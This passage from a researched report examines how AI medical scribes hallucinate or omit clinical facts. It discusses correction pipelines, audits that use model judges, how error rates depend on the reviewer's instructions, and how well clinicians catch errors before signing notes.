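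The fourth step also has a weakness. If the shortening removes the woman's "no" to chest pain and the draft reports chest pain, the detector can flag the error, but the model that corrects the sentence doesn't receive her answer. It can delete the symptom but has no basis for recording that she denied it.

The ablation, a test that adds the parts one at a time, used Llama-3.2-3B. Scores are out of 100.

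| Version | Records, ROUGE-L | Records, BERTScore | Conversations, ROUGE-L | Conversations, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10.65 | 81.90 | 12.53 | 83.99 |
| With shortened source | 11.30 | 80.92 | 10.70 | 83.60 |
| With correction as well | 11.42 | 82.45 | 11.21 | 84.67 |
| With controller as well | 21.62 | 84.50 | 24.99 | 86.32 |

Both scores measure similarity to a reference summary, so the ablation doesn't show which part reduced hallucinations, or whether any did. Nearly all the gain in ROUGE-L came with the controller, which only decides when to stop. Extra rounds of correction could change the text, but Piya and Beheshti don't explain how those rounds would double its overlap with the reference.

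A small Llama model rated hallucination in the finished summaries from 1 (none) to 5 (major). On the records, the full pipeline scored 1.88, compared with 2.11 for the summarizing model alone. On the conversations, the scores were 2.08 and 2.20. That gap of 0.12 is small compared with the standard deviation of the pipeline's scores, which was 1.08, and nobody checked the Llama model's ratings against a clinician's.

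In a survey, 23 people with mixed backgrounds saw a much larger improvement, about two points on a similar scale. They read only three cases, and all the drafts contained hallucinated content, so the survey couldn't show how correction affects a good draft.

In one published example, a man with depression had nausea so severe that he had suicidal thoughts the previous night, with a plan to use carbon monoxide. The draft included a false history of car accidents and wrongly described his physical examination as normal. The correction removed both errors. The draft also left out the suicidal thoughts and the plan, and they are still missing from the corrected version because the detector checks only what the draft contains.

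*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) studied SOAP notes from 250 artificial consultations. A small Gemma model trained for the task wrote each note, and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked it. If the note failed, Gemma revised it up to four times. The total number of critical hallucinations fell from 26 to 6, though it rose at one step.

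The team, from the health company Optum, found that Gemma damaged good sections when it rewrote a whole note. For example, it copied the plan into the assessment while adding a missing fact. Telling it to leave the good sections alone didn't work well enough, so software now copies every unflagged section unchanged.

This small model made good use of corrections, unlike Llama in Jang and colleagues' experiment. It had been trained on the task and received its previous note, whereas Llama received only a list of errors. The scoring may also have favored the small model, because the same checker requested the changes and counted the remaining errors. No clinician read the notes. Checking was also expensive, accounting for 91% of the cost when GPT-4.1 wrote the notes instead.

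### When review makes a note worse

Suppose a note has E hallucinated findings on average. A reviewer finds a share d of them and corrects a share c of those it finds, but its rewriting adds m new ones. The expected number afterwards is

E × (1 − d × c) + m

The earlier Cluster2Sent illustration had 1.2 errors per note. If the reviewer finds 60% of them, corrects 90% of those it finds and adds 0.1 new errors per note, the result is 1.2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) + 0.1, or about 0.65 errors per note, a net reduction of nearly half.

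Review helps less when the draft has fewer errors. With these numbers, it adds more errors than it removes if drafts average fewer than 0.1 / 0.54 ≈ 0.19 errors per note, or about one error in every five notes. It would raise the error rate of Tortus's last fixed-field prompt from 0.12 per note to about 0.16. The formula counts all errors equally, so review could still be worthwhile if it removed false allergies and added only trivial mistakes.

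False alarms largely determine m. In a note of 29 sentences, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of the correct sentences sends about 1.4 of them to be rewritten. If 7% of those rewrites introduce an error, m is 0.1. If half do, m is 0.7, and even the note with 1.2 errors ends up slightly worse, with 1.25.

A second review would lower the errors per note from 0.65 to 0.40 if it found 60% of the remaining errors. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, 40% of the original errors, or 0.48 per note, will remain however many times it runs.

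In Jang and colleagues' correction experiment, Llama's explanations on the questions about discharge notes contained 17 pairs of statements that contradicted each other. After it received those pairs, only 6 remained in its new answers to the same questions. But it also answered other questions again because of different errors, and those answers contained 19 new contradictory pairs, so the total rose to 25. GPT-5.4-mini went from 10 pairs to 3, 2 of which were new.

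The value of m also depends on the reviewer's instructions. Hossain and colleagues tested an add-only revision, in which d was zero and m was about nine by their judge's count.

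## An audit of three commercial scribes, and why error rates disagree

A clinic that buys an AI scribe receives finished notes and usually can't inspect the stages that produced them. In the August 2026 audit *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes from the outside by giving them the same 142 consultations. They found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the notes. They also found that, in a sample of the same notes, the share counted as having an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on which model reviewed the notes and what instruction it received.

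Sebastian Fox, the physician who led the audit, works at Composo, which sells software for evaluating AI systems. Composo makes none of the three scribes, but it stands to gain if buyers decide that scribes need independent checks. The team published its prompts, its findings and the models' verdicts. It withheld the notes and the product names, so outsiders can repeat the method on other scribes but can't recheck the figures for these three.

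### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

The team used all 57 consultations from PriMock57, 45 from ACI-Bench and 40 scenarios of its own. Thirty of its own scenarios contained traps, meaning details that scribes tend to mishandle. Verified errors appeared in 17% of the notes on the team's scenarios, 28% of those on ACI-Bench and 43% of those on PriMock57, so the traps did not inflate the overall rate.

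Scribe A received written transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, using different templates. Scribes B and C listened to the audio and produced one note each. With one consultation missing for A and B, that made 565 notes. The team then looked for errors in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 suspected errors.
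2. The team dropped the 7,780 that the model had rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Two sceptical models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, compared each remaining candidate with the transcript and the note and tried to refute it. Both upheld 423 candidates, and both rejected 4,663.
4. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 cases on which they disagreed and upheld 195 of them, for a total of 618.

The 618 findings include duplicates, because several passes could report the same error. When a model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 errors remained, or 0.47 per note. They occurred in 177 of the 565 notes (31%). If the errors had been independent, about 37% of notes would have had at least one, so they clustered slightly.

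Some of these errors might not occur in a clinic, where the record system supplies the patient's name and sex. One scribe described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient said his pain "started yesterday", and the note gave the date as August 9, 2026, which the scribe had worked out from the day of the test. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error only from 31.3% to 24.8%, because just 37 of the 177 notes with errors had no other kind. A scribe connected to patient records could have an error rate below or above 24.8%, since a record might prevent other errors or might conflict with what the patient says.

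The 31.3% also includes notes whose only errors were not hallucinated findings. Additions and wrong statements made up 63% of the 618 findings, and omissions made up 23%. The rest were misplaced text or errors that the team's software could not classify. Omissions occurred in 87 notes, so at least 90 notes had an error of another kind. The share of notes with an error other than an omission is therefore between 16% and 31%.

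### Which stage the errors point to

The audit covers finished notes, but some errors still reveal the stage that caused them. The table shows four cases.

| In the consultation | In the note | What the scribe received | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telephone call about a rash, in which the doctor says they would normally examine the patient but can't | A physical examination section describing the rash | Audio | Note writing |
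| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | An aspirin allergy | Audio | Unclear |
| The patient still has to arrange an ECG with reception | An ECG performed in clinic that day | Audio | Probably note writing |
| The doctor proposes a thumb splint, then chooses a brace instead | The thumb splint, recorded as applied | Transcript | Note writing |

In the telephone call, speech recognition could have missed the doctor's remark about not being able to examine the patient. But the writing model, rather than speech recognition, turned the patient's description into a doctor's observation by moving the history into the objective part of the note. The next doctor to read the note would believe that a clinician had looked at the rash. Scribes B and C made about 13 errors of this type across ten consultations. Fox and colleagues can't give a rate because they don't know how many of the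 other consultations were remote.

The splint is the clearest case. The doctor corrected the plan almost at once ("sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm"), and Scribe A had those words in its transcript but still wrote "Thumb spica applied". Scribe B, working from the audio, made the same mistake. The system that Krishna and colleagues built in 2020 similarly listed metformin as a prescription after the doctor had chosen another drug. The splint findings all come from one consultation, so they show that this error can happen but not how common it is.

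Scribe C wrote that the ECG had been done. It worked from audio, so its speech recognition may have missed the words about booking a slot. However, Scribe A also recorded planned tests as done, and it worked from written transcripts. This kind of error can therefore occur without a mishearing, though one could have contributed here.

The aspirin allergy could have come from either stage. Speech recognition may have written "aspirin" for an unclear sound, much as Whisper writes phrases for background noise. Or the transcript may have contained no answer and the writing model filled in the allergy section anyway. The software may even have correctly recognized a word that the human transcriber could not. The scribe's own transcript would help show which happened, but Fox and colleagues compared the notes with the transcripts that came with the consultations.

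A few errors do look like mishearings, because what the scribe wrote sounds like what was said. Scribe C changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine, and a spoken temperature of 37°C to 13.7°C. But the drug error might instead have come from a writing model replacing an uncommon name with a common one.

Verified errors appeared in 21% of Scribe A's notes, 40% of Scribe B's and 42% of Scribe C's. Only Scribe A worked from transcripts, so speech recognition may explain some of the difference, but the three products also differ in their models, prompts and templates. Isolating the effect of speech recognition would require running one product twice on each consultation, once with the audio and once with a correct transcript.

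Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, measured the two stages separately. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes, four of which also produced transcripts. Compared with professional transcripts, their transcripts had an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note. Only 19.5% of these errors did affect it, or nearly three per visit.

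Better transcripts did not reliably lead to better notes. One product made 6.3 such transcript errors per visit and another made 20.9, but their notes omitted or misstated almost the same share of the key facts (23.2% and 22.1%). Most of the errors in the notes were omissions, so the writing stage probably caused the majority. Drug errors were an important exception, because many seemed to start with a drug name that speech recognition got wrong. They were also the most common kind of mistake the team identified when reading through the notes.

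### What two clinicians made of the findings

Models had proposed and judged all 618 findings in the audit, so Fox and colleagues had clinicians check a sample. Fox judged 21 randomly chosen findings and nine candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, all mixed together and unlabeled. He upheld 20 of the 21 findings. A clinician with no other role in the study then judged 12 different findings, mixed with four rejected candidates, and upheld all 12. The samples are small, but they suggest that few of the 618 findings are false positives.

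Both clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be genuine errors. In one case, a doctor had explained that a rash is a warning sign of meningitis if it does not fade under pressure. The note implied that the patient had such a rash, although it also described the patient's rash as one that does fade. The sceptical models had unanimously rejected this candidate.

These 13 came from a pool of 1,697 rejected candidates that the models had rated highly important. If clinicians accepted even half of that pool, about 850 findings would be added to the 618. The share of notes with an error would grow less than the number of findings, because many of the additions would duplicate one another or fall in notes that already had a verified error. Still, the audit's 31.3% is probably well below the rate a clinician would report after reading the same list of suspected errors.

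Neither set of checks included an accusation that the team knew to be false, which weakens both results. The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, but people who tend to agree with any plausible accusation would have given much the same answers. A separate test provides some evidence that Fox does not accept every accusation. Of ten alleged omissions that the models had rejected, he felt able to judge eight and rejected all of them too. But most of those items showed him only part of the note.

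### Same notes, different instructions

To measure the effect of the instruction, Fox and colleagues used 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 suspected errors. Under the strict instruction, which produced the 31.3% figure, the model had to reject a suspected error if it could defend the note at all or was unsure. Acceptable defences included paraphrase, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. The lenient instruction had the model judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected before signing, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

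| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one | Upheld errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.9 |

The "lenient" instruction makes it easier to uphold an accusation against a scribe, so the scribes do worse under it. The first and last rows both use Claude Opus 5 with the same notes, transcripts and settings, and differ only in the instruction. Under the lenient instruction, the model upheld every accusation that the full panel had upheld, plus 889 more.

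The choice of model also affected the error rate. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The combined figure was not halfway between theirs because GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude Opus 5 in 531 of the 812 disagreements across the whole audit. The 31.3% therefore depends heavily on the stricter reviewer.

The 97% is not a rate of hallucinated findings. Part of the increase comes from text under the wrong heading, such as a symptom that the patient did report but whose placement may need correcting. In the sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the accusations about misplaced text, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

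The strict instruction also skews the mix of errors, because it favours those that a model can check directly against the transcript. Across the whole audit, the sceptical models upheld 32% of suspected errors in doses and other values and 25% of suspected fabrications, but only 6% of suspected omissions and 5% of suspected cases of a plan written up as done. The audit therefore probably undercounts errors of that last kind, such as the ECG error, more than it undercounts wrong doses.

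Even comparisons between products changed with the instruction. Under the strict instruction, the share of suspected errors that the models upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient one, the ratio was only 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A buyer who receives error rates from two vendors can't tell which product is better unless both vendors used the same reviewer and the same instruction.

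### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

The strict instruction allowed justified clinical inference as one defence. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani and colleagues argue that every evaluation should accept such inference, because penalising it would push developers towards poorer notes. Their literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims, while a second judge that accepted reasonable inferences flagged 9.1%.

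Part of that drop has nothing to do with inference. For one sample note, the team lists ten claims that the literal judge flagged and the second judge accepted. Five of them are not hallucinations because they only change the wording, such as "emesis" for vomiting, or lisinopril for Zestril, a brand of the same drug. The second judge also had medical reference material and looked for support in facts from all four parts of the SOAP note, so accepting inferences was not the only difference between the judges. The team does not report how much of the drop came from it.

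One of the other five claims shows the risk of this tolerance. The sample note describes the patient as "Alert, in no acute distress". The instructions permit that kind of phrase if the patient's vital signs are normal, and the judge accepted it on that basis. But although the doctor pressed on the patient's abdomen and listened to his bowels, the transcript contains no pulse, blood pressure, temperature or other vital signs.

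Fox and colleagues instead hold that neither standard is more authoritative than the other, and that an error rate can be interpreted only alongside the method that produced it.

The table illustrates the disagreement by applying the wording of the four instructions to three statements that a scribe might write about the invented visit. The patient is a breathless woman who takes 250 micrograms of digoxin, a heart drug. Nobody asks about her medical history, and her doctor says that the cause of her breathlessness could be her heart or her lungs.

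| Statement in the draft | Literal judge | Judge that accepts inference | Strict sceptic | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "History of heart disease" | Error | No error | No error | Probably an error |
| "Heart failure", as the diagnosis | Error | Probably no error | Could go either way | Error |
| "Digoxin 125 micrograms" | Error | Error | Error | Error |

All four standards count the wrong dose as an error, but they differ on the history of heart disease. The word "strict" adds to the confusion because it can describe opposite approaches. The literal judge is strict about the note and flags anything the transcript does not state, while the strict sceptic is strict about alleged errors and rejects them if the note is defensible. An audit that describes its method as strict could therefore report a high error rate or a low one.

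The second row shows why accepting inferences is risky. Breathlessness, swollen ankles and digoxin suggest heart failure, but the doctor had not decided whether the cause was the heart or the lungs. A judge whose only test is whether a trained clinician could draw the conclusion would probably accept the diagnosis.

Fox and colleagues are right that no single total is the true error rate, but one way of counting can be better than another for a particular purpose. A doctor about to sign a note needs to know which statements the software inferred, so an audit for that doctor could count inferences separately. A scribe could also avoid the problem by writing "Takes digoxin, reason not discussed", which would pass all four standards and prompt the doctor to ask.

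### What other audits count

Published audits of AI-written notes differ in what they counted, what they called an error and who looked for it.

For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues wrote 11 scripts based on real visits. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's while one of two commercial scribes listened. The residents then looked for errors in the 44 resulting notes.

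Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave ChatGPT-4 professional transcripts of 14 simulated visits and a one-line request for a SOAP note. They ran each transcript through the model three times. Two raters compared the notes with a checklist of facts each note should contain. Anderson and colleagues, from the same university, reused those visits and checklists to test five scribes.

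In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) studied 97 real visits recorded by a scribe from the vendor Suki. They compared Suki's notes with notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings. Two clinicians rated each note without knowing who or what had written it.

| Audit | Who or what wrote the notes | How reviewers found errors | Result | Omissions, as a share of errors |
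|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes | Models proposed errors, then tried to refute them | 31.3% of notes | 23% |
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | Residents read the notes after acting out the visit | 70% of notes; 2.9 errors per note | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Four commercial scribes and a free one | Raters used a checklist | 26.3% of key facts; 16.4 errors per note | 76% |
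| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Raters used a checklist | 23.6 errors per note | 86% |
| Palm and colleagues | Suki's scribe | Clinicians answered one yes-or-no question | Hallucination in 31% of notes | Not counted |

The checklist explains much of the gap between 2.9 and 16.4 errors per note. If 16.4 errors amount to 26.3% of the key facts, the checklists averaged about 62 facts per visit. A rater with a checklist marks every missing item, but a resident who relies on memory notices only some. The visits and the products also differed, so the checklist may not explain all the gap.

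ChatGPT-4 and the five scribes are easier to compare because the visits and checklists were the same. ChatGPT-4 made 23.6 errors per note, while the scribes averaged 16.4, even including the free one, which got wrong or omitted 46% of the key facts. The scribes also had to transcribe the audio, whereas ChatGPT-4 started from professional transcripts. The scribes may have done better because they used newer models or better prompts than the single line given to ChatGPT-4.

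The error rates reported by Biro and colleagues differ from those of Fox and colleagues mostly because of omissions. Biro's residents reported 88 omissions in 44 notes, or two per note. Fox's audit found about 0.1 per note, assuming duplicate reports were equally common for every type of error. The rates for additions and wrong statements are much closer, at 0.45 per note in Biro's study and about 0.3 in Fox's. The Tortus study, which used doctors as reviewers, found an average of 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note. The three studies define these errors differently, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

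To learn why their models had rejected so many omissions, Fox and colleagues had a model re-read 40 of the rejected ones. In 17 the missing fact was not important enough, in nine that kind of note did not need it, and in ten it appeared elsewhere in the note. A human reviewer who expected to find an allergy under "allergies" might count it as missing even if the plan mentioned it. Model judges are also poor at detecting absent facts, as the team's omission benchmark showed. Yet the team found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot in which physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

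The published hallucination rates in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, from 1.47% to 61.6%, also reflect differences in task and method. The lowest is the Tortus rate, which is per note sentence. If errors were independent, roughly a third of notes would contain at least one hallucination at that rate. That share is close to the results of both Fox and Palm, but the three figures measure different things. Fox's includes omissions and excludes justified inferences, while Palm's depends on what each reviewer took "hallucination" to mean.

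Small samples also widen the spread in error rates. The review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* includes a study in which 4 of 11 ChatGPT notes (36%) contained fictitious details. With so few notes, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 65%, which covers most of the per-note rates in the table.

Of these studies, only Palm and colleagues had the same reviewers read an AI note and a physician's note for every visit. The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The physicians had not taken part in the visits, so they could not have added unspoken examination findings from memory. They may have misheard something, added a stock phrase or drawn a reasonable inference. Palm and colleagues give no examples, so the 20% could reflect careless notes or strict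 reviewers. One physician wrote all the notes for each specialty, so the human rate is based on five people.

Reviewers can prefer AI notes even when those notes contain more hallucinations, so a high quality score is weak evidence that a note is free of false findings. The reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%, and they rated the AI notes as more thorough. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* also rated the notes from all six scribes it tested as good to excellent, despite persistent omissions.

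Palm and colleagues report high agreement between their reviewers on the hallucination question. But Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* reports that the company's raters could not agree on what counts as a hallucination when they tested the same kind of rating form on 84 pairs of notes. The 11-point gap between AI and physician notes may still be real, because each reviewer read both notes for a visit and probably applied the same personal standard to each. Different reviewers could have produced figures quite different from 31% and 20%.

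## Errors in clinics, and the clinician who signs the note

The clinician is the last stage of an AI scribe's pipeline and, having been present at the consultation, can catch errors that no model could detect from a transcript. Fox and colleagues audited drafts that nobody had corrected, so their figure of 31.3% applies to drafts rather than signed notes. The share of signed notes with an error also depends on how many errors clinicians notice.

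### What physicians found in their own drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to create 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports their assessments of 356 of the drafts. On a short form, the physicians rated the severity of four kinds of problem from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected the problem).

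| Problem | Drafts with the problem | Of these, severity 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (nobody discussed it) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (discussed, but wrong in the note) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

A "hallucination" on the form is a fabrication in this report's terms, and most "accidental inclusions" are distortions. For example, one draft listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when the patient's spouse was taking it. Between 41 and 74 drafts (11.5% to 20.8%) therefore had a hallucinated finding, depending on how many had both a hallucination and an accidental inclusion.

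Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but 22% of the hallucinations were serious, compared with 11% of the omissions. The counts are small, though Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern in the Tortus study.

Nineteen of the 356 drafts (5.3%) had at least one problem rated 4 or 5. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician had not proposed it. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. If these drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious.

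Self-assessment is weak because physicians can report only the errors they notice. Those in the pilot relied on memory, usually a few hours after the visit, and nobody compared the drafts with recordings. They were also volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

The effect of missed errors can be large. Suppose physicians report a serious error in a share r of drafts, and they notice a share d of the drafts that have one. The true share is then r/d, and the share with a serious error that the physician misses is

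r × (1 − d) / d

The table applies this to the pilot's 5.3%, with three invented values of d.

| Share of faulty drafts noticed (d) | Drafts that really had a serious error | Drafts with a serious error nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 67% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| 33% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

The same survey result could come from a review stage that catches nearly everything or one that misses most serious errors. The pilot provides no estimate of d. The form also prompted physicians to look for errors, so they may notice fewer in ordinary work.

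### How often reviewers miss a planted error

One way to measure d is to plant known errors in drafts and count how many of them reviewers correct. The closest experiment used replies to patients' messages, not consultation notes. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four.

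Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes errors in four AI-drafted replies. One misspelled a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five physicians flagged that error. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty reply unedited, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

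These results don't transfer directly to consultation notes. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check the draft against memory, whereas catching errors in the message drafts depended mainly on medical knowledge and attention. On the other hand, people find it harder to stay alert for rare errors, and 22% of the message drafts were faulty, while physicians rated 5.3% of the drafts at UC Davis as having a serious error.

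This problem is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Medical Economics (2026) quotes a 2025 warning from Australia's health safety commission that clinicians are susceptible to it when they assume a scribe's output is accurate and complete. Clinicians may therefore check a scribe less carefully if it makes fewer errors, which would cancel part of the improvement.

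Older dictation systems provide evidence from real notes. A doctor dictated, speech recognition software transcribed the dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) gives the number of errors at each stage.

| Stage | Errors in 75 discharge summaries | Errors in 83 office notes |
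|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 3,892 | 2,513 |
| After the transcriptionist | 195 | 128 |
| After the doctor signed | 163 | 53 |

The transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors in both kinds of document. The doctors' review then reduced the remaining errors by 59% in office notes, but by only 16% in discharge summaries. In the summaries, drug errors fell from 14 to 6, while the number of errors in diagnoses (9), symptoms (7) and physical examinations (14) did not change.

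*For the record*, a 2026 review, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is encouraging, but the dictation counts show that much of such an improvement can come from a transcriptionist. AI scribe notes usually don't go through a transcriptionist, so the doctor has to catch all the errors in a quick read.

### What clinicians change before signing

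Software can count the edits in every note, so editing is a tempting measure of review. In the vendor's figures for 960 notes at UC Davis, the median share of words changed was 9%, and physicians had left 14.9% of the notes exactly as drafted. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) report in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* that clinicians in Hawaii left 21.1% of 494 notes unedited.

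A clinician may have read a note carefully and left it unedited. In the UC Davis sample, physicians had no concerns about 68% of drafts, so they apparently edited many that were already sound. The important measure would be whether they changed the drafts with serious errors, but the pilot does not report it.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and signed versions of 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in California. They divided the changes into 713 units, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences. Of these units, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% drugs and 26% diagnoses. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg twice a day.

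Clinicians do more than polish the wording, but many of these edits added detail instead of correcting an error. A clinician who changes "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" may be adding something they knew but nobody said during the visit. Guo and colleagues also had no recordings to check the notes against, so a false finding left in the signed note would look like text the clinician had approved.

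Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, report that clinicians in a hospital trial on Australia's Gold Coast used 58% of the AI text verbatim, based on 21 pairs of drafts and final notes. But the figure is a ROUGE-1 F1 score, which falls when a doctor adds words as well as when a doctor deletes them. A doctor who kept all 100 words of a draft and added 145 new ones would also get 0.58. The share of AI text that clinicians kept could therefore have been well above 58%.

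Error reports are even less complete than edits. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, collected comments that physicians at a large US hospital system submitted through their scribe's app. Over 50,123 visits, only 55 of 470 physicians submitted any, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467 comments. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments. Dai and colleagues point out that a physician may correct an error without reporting it, so a lack of comments is not evidence of safety. The comments also can't be used to determine how often the scribe made mistakes.

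### Checking a sentence against the recording

A clinician who checks a draft from memory is relying on recall that fades and may be weaker from the start if software took the notes. Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes an Edinburgh review, which warns that handing over note-taking can reduce recall. A doctor in the Gold Coast trial found unfamiliar material in a draft and could not tell whether what it described had happened. The doctor added that double-checking could take as long as writing the note.

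Linking each sentence of the note to the conversation lets the doctor check it more quickly. If the breathless woman's draft contains "reports chest pain", the doctor can click on the sentence and hear her say she has had none. The link should lead to the audio as well as the transcript, because if speech recognition turned "digoxin" into "doxepin", the transcript will appear to confirm the wrong drug.

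A link helps only if the doctor opens it and the software has chosen the right passage. In the *KOSMOS* tests, the cited turns fully supported at most 92% of sentences. A sentence with no link should attract attention, but it may still be true, since the doctor may have examined the patient without speaking.

Links can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link to click. Topaz, an outside expert quoted in The Hospitalist, says omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. To catch an omission, the doctor has to remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing.

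Software could use the links in reverse to show the parts of the conversation that support nothing in the note. Those parts make up most of a typical conversation, so a doctor would have to read a lot of greetings and small talk. A list of only the clinically important facts missing from the note would be shorter, but the detectors tested so far miss many omissions and raise false alarms.

None of these studies measured whether links help clinicians catch more errors. The Hawaiian clinics' vendor deletes the recordings after 30 days. At OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, the system deletes them after a week, according to Meijer and de Jong (2026) in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. If a patient disputes a note two months later, neither side can check it against the recording.

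Meijer and de Jong also found that their usual way of checking notes was unsafe for AI drafts. Specialists there tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but an AI draft can contain mistakes that no junior doctor would make. One easily spotted error turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, the Dutch for plant care. A more dangerous draft advised a cardiology patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. Meijer and de Jong now advise reading every line of a draft.

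### Errors that patients found after signing

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) reported errors that had reached patients. Healthwatch, England's statutory patient watchdog, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 accounts from people who chose to respond. Several of these respondents had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually got it corrected.

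*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more of the watchdog's cases, which made the news at the end of August. One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The error left the patient with a false diagnosis. Another scribe recorded advice to continue Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. A third left out a consultant's instruction about a repeat prescription for migraine.

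These cases show that distortions, fabrications and omissions can all get past review, but not how often, because people with a bad experience are more likely to respond. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own note-taking.

Patients can also check the note, but only if they see it and know what it should contain. Among poll respondents with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their clinicians may not have used one. In the whole poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's output.

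### How a signed error enters later notes

Once a clinician signs a note, doctors copy from it into other notes, staff assign codes based on it, and AI tools summarise it. The signed note is then an intermediate output in a new pipeline, and the people and software that use it may have no access to the original conversation.

Suppose the draft for the breathless woman includes "history of heart disease", which the model inferred from her digoxin, and her doctor signs it without noticing. Six months later she sees a surgeon whose scribe can read her record, and the new draft includes the same phrase. The surgeon now sees two notes that agree, but the second adds no evidence because it came from the first.

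This error is harder to detect than an ordinary hallucinated finding. A checker that compares the new draft with the record, as VeriFact does, would label the statement supported. A checker that used only the new conversation would flag it, but would also flag every correct detail that the scribe took from the record.

Access to the record also prevents errors. Meijer and de Jong explain that their scribe can match a spoken "diuretic" to the patient's prescription for furosemide 20 mg once a day. But if the record lists the wrong dose, the same feature will copy it into the new note. Some clinicians do catch carried-over errors. Guo and colleagues found clinicians deleting symptoms that seemed to have carried over from earlier context without support in the current visit.

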